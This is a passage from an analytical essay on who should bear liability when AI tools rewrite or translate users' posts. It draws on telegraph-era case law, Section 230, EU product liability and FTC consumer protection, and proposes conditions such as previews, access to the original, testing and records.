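Users could prevent errors by reading every rewrite, but at five seconds per rewrite and $20 an hour for their time, this would cost about $27,800, nearly three times what the rewrites are worth. They would do better to skip the review and accept $5,000 of liability, which still leaves them $2,500 ahead. The outcome is the same as under immunity, except that the clinic can sue them.

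If software flagged the riskiest 2% of rewrites, reviewing only those would cost about $556. But only the provider can build the flags, and it has little reason to do so if users bear all the liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in preventing it. It adds that current rules expose the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

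*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) makes a related argument about copyright. It argues that punishing users cannot stop a model from copying if they have no control over it, so the provider should sometimes pay instead. This is convincing when a platform rewrites a post silently, but less so when a patient could have read the five words "The clinic billed me twice" before posting them.

Users may end up with some of the blame even if the law doesn't single them out. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI. About 36% initially assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked for the fault to be divided again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the measure,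 some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. None of the four scenarios involved a rewritten post, but the results would give a platform's lawyer good reason to tell a jury that the software made the mistake.

### What the result depends on

Strict liability fails in the example because the provider cannot raise its price. If it could charge 0.3 cents a rewrite instead of 0.25, it would break even, and strict liability would also produce $7,000. Users would probably pay that, since each rewrite is worth a cent to them. Victims would be better off than under negligence, because the provider would compensate them for the last 1,000 errors too.

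*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies AI to other businesses. In this model, making the supplier liable for accidents changes nobody's profits or spending on safety, because the supplier raises its fees. That is plausible for a firm that sells a model to platforms, but a social network often offers its rewrite button for free, so it has no fee to raise.

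Strict liability can also be the better rule when a platform is free. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, study platforms that earn so much from advertising that they charge users nothing. These platforms take the same precautions under strict liability as under negligence, but strict liability attracts more users because the compensation works like a rebate for joining. In their model, however, the users suffer the harm and the platform earns enough to pay for it. In the example, the clinic may never have joined the platform, and the provider earns too little to pay for the harm.

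This also assumes that everyone harmed makes a successful claim. If victims recovered less than 40% of the harm, a provider would expect to pay less than $2,000 in damages, so it would save money by skipping the check even under a negligence rule. Strict liability would do no better at the original price, because the provider would skip the check if victims recovered less than half of the harm and withdraw the tool if they recovered more.

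The real share is probably well below 40%, because few people sue over a dollar and the patient and the clinic may not know that a model changed the post. Spier and Van Loo suggest damages above the victim's loss, or enforcement by a public agency, when victims don't know whom to blame or cannot afford to sue.

If the average error did less than 50 cents of harm, the check would cost more than it saved, and a careful provider could reasonably skip it. If the average was $3, a provider immune from liability would still earn $2,500 while doing $15,000 of harm, $5,000 more than the tool was worth to anyone. An average of $1 could also come from 4,999 harmless errors and one that costs a clinic $5,000. A large company can absorb that loss, but a small one might need insurance.

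The 0.5% is a guess at how often a change does harm. Belem and colleagues measured much higher rates of changed certainty, but many of those changes would harm nobody.

### Advice to avoid rewrites

Legal uncertainty can have much the same effect as strict liability. The provider in the example makes only $500 after paying for the check, so it would withdraw the tool if it expected to spend more than that on lawyers, even if it thought it would win every case.

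Crowell & Moring's advice of August 2026 shows how this might affect design. The firm tells platforms that want the strongest claim to Section 230 protection to avoid "prompt design, rewrites, and defaults steering outputs based on their content" and to avoid generating new or edited content from what users say. This is sensible advice for a client that wants to keep its immunity, especially after Bouck, and Prodigy's lawyers might have given similar advice in 1995. But it gives a platform the same reason to drop a faithful translation tool as to drop one that deletes users' doubts.

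Crowell & Moring also recommends documenting guardrails against invented content, so current law encourages some useful precautions. But a platform cannot be sure that a court will give it credit for them, and not rewriting at all is safer.

One law firm's advice doesn't show what its clients did. LinkedIn had replaced "Enhance your post" with a proofreader a month earlier, but it explained the change in terms of users' voices rather than liability.

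Spier and Van Loo object to rules that discourage precautions. They think the courts in the CompuServe and Prodigy cases gave too much weight to whether a service had edited content in the past, because a company could then defend itself by pointing out that it had taken no precautions. They would ask what the platform was technically and financially able to prevent. For a rewriting tool, the question would be whether the company could have caught the missing "I can't prove it" at a reasonable cost.

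### How courts treated garbled telegrams

American courts faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when telegraph operators converted messages into Morse code and back and sometimes delivered different words from the ones the customer had written.

In June 1887 Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, sent his agent in Kansas a telegram in a private code. "Bay" meant "I have bought", but the agent received "buy". In Morse code, "a" and "u" differ by one dot. The agent bought about 300,000 pounds of wool, and Primrose lost more than $20,000.

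Primrose had paid $1.15 for the message. For an extra half of that fee, Western Union would have repeated it, telegraphing it back to the originating office for comparison. The company's terms limited its liability for an unrepeated message to the fee, even if its employees had been negligent. For a repeated message, the limit was fifty times the fee, unless the customer also bought insurance. At the 2% rate for long distances, insuring the message for $20,000 would have cost $400.

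The US Supreme Court upheld these terms in *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph* in 1894. The company could not exempt itself entirely from liability for negligence, but it could offer a cheap service at the customer's risk and a safer one for more money. The Court quoted an earlier Kentucky judgment that such a term only "fixes the price of that responsibility". In the Court's later decision in *Postal Telegraph-Cable Co. v. Warren-Godwin Lumber Co.*, Chief Justice White described the Primrose terms similarly, as a reasonable adjustment of the charge to the company's responsibility.

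Some state courts disagreed. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Tyler, Ullman & Co. v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1871), a firm telegraphed New York to sell 100 shares, but the message arrived as an order to sell 1,000. Replacing the other 900 cost the firm $729.77. The court held the term void, reasoning that Western Union had already taken money to send the message correctly, so the customer received nothing in return for giving up the right to sue.

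In *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1887), the Maine Supreme Judicial Court awarded $80 to a lumber dealer who lost money when the word "ten" disappeared from a telegraphed price. The judges asked why customers should have to pay extra to guard against the company's own negligence.

Most American courts agreed with the Supreme Court, but the minority view fits rewriting tools better. Repeating a telegram occupied the line and its operators a second time, so charging for it made sense. Software can compare two versions of a post for very little. Western Union also could not tell what Primrose's code meant or how much money depended on it, whereas the patient's post is in plain language. A platform could reply that its users often pay nothing and can see the rewrite before it goes out, which telegraph customers could not do without paying more. That reply is fair for a rewrite button with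 a clear preview, but not for a silent rewrite.

In the telegraph cases, the Supreme Court distinguished claims by people who received a telegram, because they could not have agreed to the company's terms in advance. The clinic is in the same position as those recipients.

The Maine court held the dealer to the wrong price, reasoning that the party who chose to use the telegraph should bear the loss rather than an innocent recipient. By the same reasoning, a patient who chose the rewrite button might have to answer to the clinic first and then recover from the platform. If the platform rewrote the post without telling the patient, the loss might fall on the platform instead, because it chose the method.

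Telegraph law became much harsher on customers in one respect when the US Supreme Court held in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Esteve Bros. & Co* (1921) that senders were bound by a limit on liability they had never seen. The limit was part of the rates the company had filed with a federal regulator, and the law required the company to charge everyone on the same terms. A social network's terms have no such status, so the case is a poor precedent for enforcing a limit in its small print.

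### Conditions for protection

The telegraph cases suggest a compromise in which a company can limit its liability only if it gives people a real way to avoid errors. Legislators could do the same for models that rewrite users' words by offering a safe harbour to providers that take specific precautions. The EU's hosting exemption and American copyright law already attach conditions to protection, mainly that the provider remove material after a complaint.

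The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* describes Louis Shaheen's argument that AI companies should have to take preventive measures to qualify for Section 230 protection. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, would make reasonable steps a condition of protection for platforms in general, with procedural limits on weak lawsuits. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* favours laws against specific, well-defined harms over a general rule for or against immunity. Publishing a claim under the name of someone who never made it could be one of those harms.

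Conditional protection gives the same result as negligence in the example, but the provider knows in advance what it has to do, and a judge can check more quickly whether it did. But a fixed list of conditions becomes outdated, and a provider may follow it without improving its tool.

A sensible division of duties would make users responsible for whether their claims are true and providers responsible for whether a rewrite makes the same claims. Each can check their own part, since the patient has the bank statements and the provider has both versions of the post. The conditions should then concern the provider's duty. In the example, the provider would keep offering the tool as long as the conditions cost it no more than $500 above the cost of the check.

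#### Preview and consent

A preview mainly protects the author, and it also protects the clinic if the author notices the mistake. Its main drawback is the time it takes the user. In the example, the check leaves 1,000 errors. Spending $556 to review 20,000 flagged rewrites is worthwhile only if the review catches more than 556 of those errors, or about one in every 36 flags.

A company could also meet the condition by highlighting every changed comma, which would be useless, so the rule should require it to highlight changed claims. For version C, a good preview might read, "You wrote that you couldn't prove this. The new version leaves that out."

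Requiring consent gives authors control over what appears under their names, but the tool will be used less because some people will ignore the request or refuse. Asking an author about every translation into every language is impractical, so translation would need a general setting and easy access to the original. Providers could get around a consent rule with a pre-ticked box or a sentence in their terms. An author's consent should not excuse the provider from testing its tool.

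#### The original and the label

Access to the original protects readers, who can see what the author wrote, and the author, who can prove it. It also helps the clinic, because readers can see that the accusation was only a suspicion. Storing the original costs little, but publishing it can do harm. Someone who used a tool to remove an insult or a doctor's name would not want readers to see the first draft. If the author approved the rewrite, only the author should have access to the draft. If the platform changed a post that the author meant to publish, readers should have access too. A company could technically comply but hide the link, or show a headline in search results without a link to the patient's words.

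A label helps readers decide how much to trust the wording, and it costs almost nothing. But it is also the easiest condition to game, because a company can put "AI may have edited this" on every post, including the ones it left alone. "Shortened by the platform" would be more informative. A label alone should never be enough for protection, because the provider in the example would then just add one and save the $2,000.

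#### Testing and records

Testing how faithful a tool is protects authors and the people they write about, including those who will never see a preview, and it need not be expensive. Having people check a random 10,000 rewrites at five seconds each would cost about $278. They should find about 50 harmful errors at the higher rate and 10 at the lower one, which is enough to tell the two rates apart. Judging harm would often take longer than five seconds, but even at a minute each the checks would cost only about $3,300, which could be spread over many millions of rewrites.

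Companies could get better results by testing on easy posts, leaving out languages where the tool does badly, or using a lenient AI judge. Kaliutau's experiment showed how much a judge's instructions can change how many errors it approves. An outside auditor should therefore choose the sample from real posts and set the standard.

Records help whichever party has to prove what happened. In Primrose's case, a relay office in Kansas had a copy of the telegram with the right words, and the next office had one with the wrong words, so the mistake must have occurred between them. A platform would need to keep the user's draft, the model's version, the instructions given to the model and the published version. The text of a million short posts might take up a gigabyte, which costs a few cents a month to store, so the loss of privacy is a bigger drawback than the expense.

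A company could defeat this condition by deleting its records before anyone complained. The Illinois court's approach to telegrams would discourage that. It presumed that the company had been careless unless the company showed how the error occurred, because only the company had the evidence. In *White, Washer & King v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1882), the federal circuit court in Kansas instead required the sender to prove gross negligence. A patient who had never seen the model's instructions would find that very hard to do.

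#### Fast correction

Fast correction helps the clinic most, because the accusation does less damage if fewer people see it. It also helps the patient if the platform restores the patient's original draft instead of deleting the post. Deciding whether to restore the draft is easier than ordinary moderation, because the platform only has to compare two texts and doesn't have to investigate the bill.

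The main cost is staff time, and a platform could save money by deleting every post that drew a complaint and recording each deletion as a correction. A business could also complain about every critical review to try to get it deleted. Requiring platforms to restore the original by default would solve much of both problems, since a business would gain little from complaining if the careful criticism stayed online.

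### Objections to conditional protection

To avoid liability, platforms might remove too much. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann, 2023) describes a model that Grimmelmann developed with Pengfei Zhang. In it, a platform knows only how likely each post is to be harmful, and can leave the post up, take it down, or pay to find out whether it is harmful. Depending on the liability rule, the platform may remove too many good posts or leave up too many bad ones.

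A rewriting platform can also publish the user's own words. If it does this out of excess caution, readers lose a neater sentence rather than the whole post. Translation is an exception, because a reader who doesn't know Spanish gains little from the Spanish original.

Small services have a stronger objection. If the check costs $2,000 however many rewrites a service makes, a forum that makes 100,000 rewrites would spend that much to prevent $400 of harm, so it should not have to run the check by itself. The model's supplier could test it once for all its customers, and the forum could then test only the effect of its own instructions. Exempting small services completely would be less fair to the clinic, whose loss does not depend on the forum's size.

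Spier and Van Loo cite research by Viscusi and Moore on whether liability discourages innovation among American manufacturers. Spending on research and development rose with liability risk where that risk was low or moderate, but fell where it was very high. Those firms made physical products, so the finding is only a rough guide to software.

People will disagree about whether a rewrite changed the meaning, as the two juries in Masson's case did about quotations. Conditional protection can reduce these disputes if it depends on whether the provider tested its tool and offered the original, rather than on whether every rewrite was perfect. However, some bad rewrites will qualify for protection. The clinic could then get version C corrected but might receive no damages from the platform. A legislature that found this loss unacceptable could require providers to pay into a compensation fund.

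Logs create a privacy risk because drafts contain things people decided not to publish, such as a diagnosis or an employee's name. A platform should not need to keep drafts that nobody posted. For published rewrites, it could encrypt the earlier version, limit access to the author and the courts, and delete it after a fixed time. A short period protects privacy better, but a clinic may take months to discover why it is losing patients, and the earlier version could be gone by then.

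The most difficult objection is that a faithful tool can spread a falsehood. Suppose the clinic never billed anyone twice, but the patient writes in Spanish that it did. If the platform translates this accurately, more people will read a false accusation. A rule about preserving meaning does not protect the clinic. The platform should be treated as if it had shown the original, which in the EU means acting on a sufficiently clear notice. The patient, who made the claim, should be the main defendant.

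That answer is weaker if the provider tells its model to make posts more persuasive, because an accurate rewrite can then do more harm than the original.

### Product liability

The law could also treat a rewriting model as a product. Common EU rules have let consumers claim compensation for damage from defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. A new directive, 2024/2853, extends those rules to software, including AI. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December that year.

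The directive makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault. It also widens their duties to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, lets courts presume what a claimant would otherwise have to prove. Both provisions would help a patient who cannot see how the platform instructed its model. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that product liability fits cases where an AI system works as a limited tool and a defect in it causes the harm. Most rewriting models fit the description of a limited tool fairly well.

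But the directive doesn't cover a clinic's loss of customers over version C, so the clinic would need a different claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive makes companies liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. Inside Privacy adds that claimants can recover for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount. The directive might help if a translation dropped the "not" from a warning about a medicine and someone became ill.

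Courts would also have to decide what makes a rewriting model defective. Every model makes errors, so one bad rewrite in a thousand may not be enough to make one defective.

Member states have been slow to pass the necessary laws. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reported in September that three had finished and twelve had drafts. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, noted on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Januschewsky, who is about to test an email app with outside users, thinks the new liability matters more than the AI Act to small firms that build software.

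The EU planned separate rules on AI liability, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and reports renewed calls for legislation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a split in the Parliament over bringing such rules back. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison suits physical injuries, but a tool that drops "I think" is harder to recognize as defective than an exploding charger, because it may look as if it is working well.

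### Consumer protection

Consumer law covers how a company designs its tool and what it tells people about it, so it can apply without settling who wrote a sentence. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Commission take action against unfair or deceptive business practices. Villanueva suggests using section 5 for Grok's fact-checks, and the argument works at least as well for rewriting.

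A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and leaving out a fact can be enough. A platform that published version C when the patient pressed "Post" would have left out that it had changed the sentence. The law also makes it risky to advertise that a tool keeps people's meaning without testing whether it does. Villanueva notes that in 2025 the FTC challenged a seller's claims about the accuracy of an AI detector, alleging that the seller had no evidence for them.

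A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A patient can't avoid a change they aren't told about. The benefits of a spelling correction might easily outweigh its risks, but those of an automatic "make this more engaging" setting might not.

A regulator can also act on thousands of small harms that nobody would sue over, the kind for which private claims work worst in the example. But its priorities can change, as when the FTC set aside a 2024 order about an AI tool because it believed the order "unduly burdens AI innovation". Consumer law would also help the clinic less than it helps the patient, because the clinic is not the tool's customer and would still need its own claim to recover its losses.
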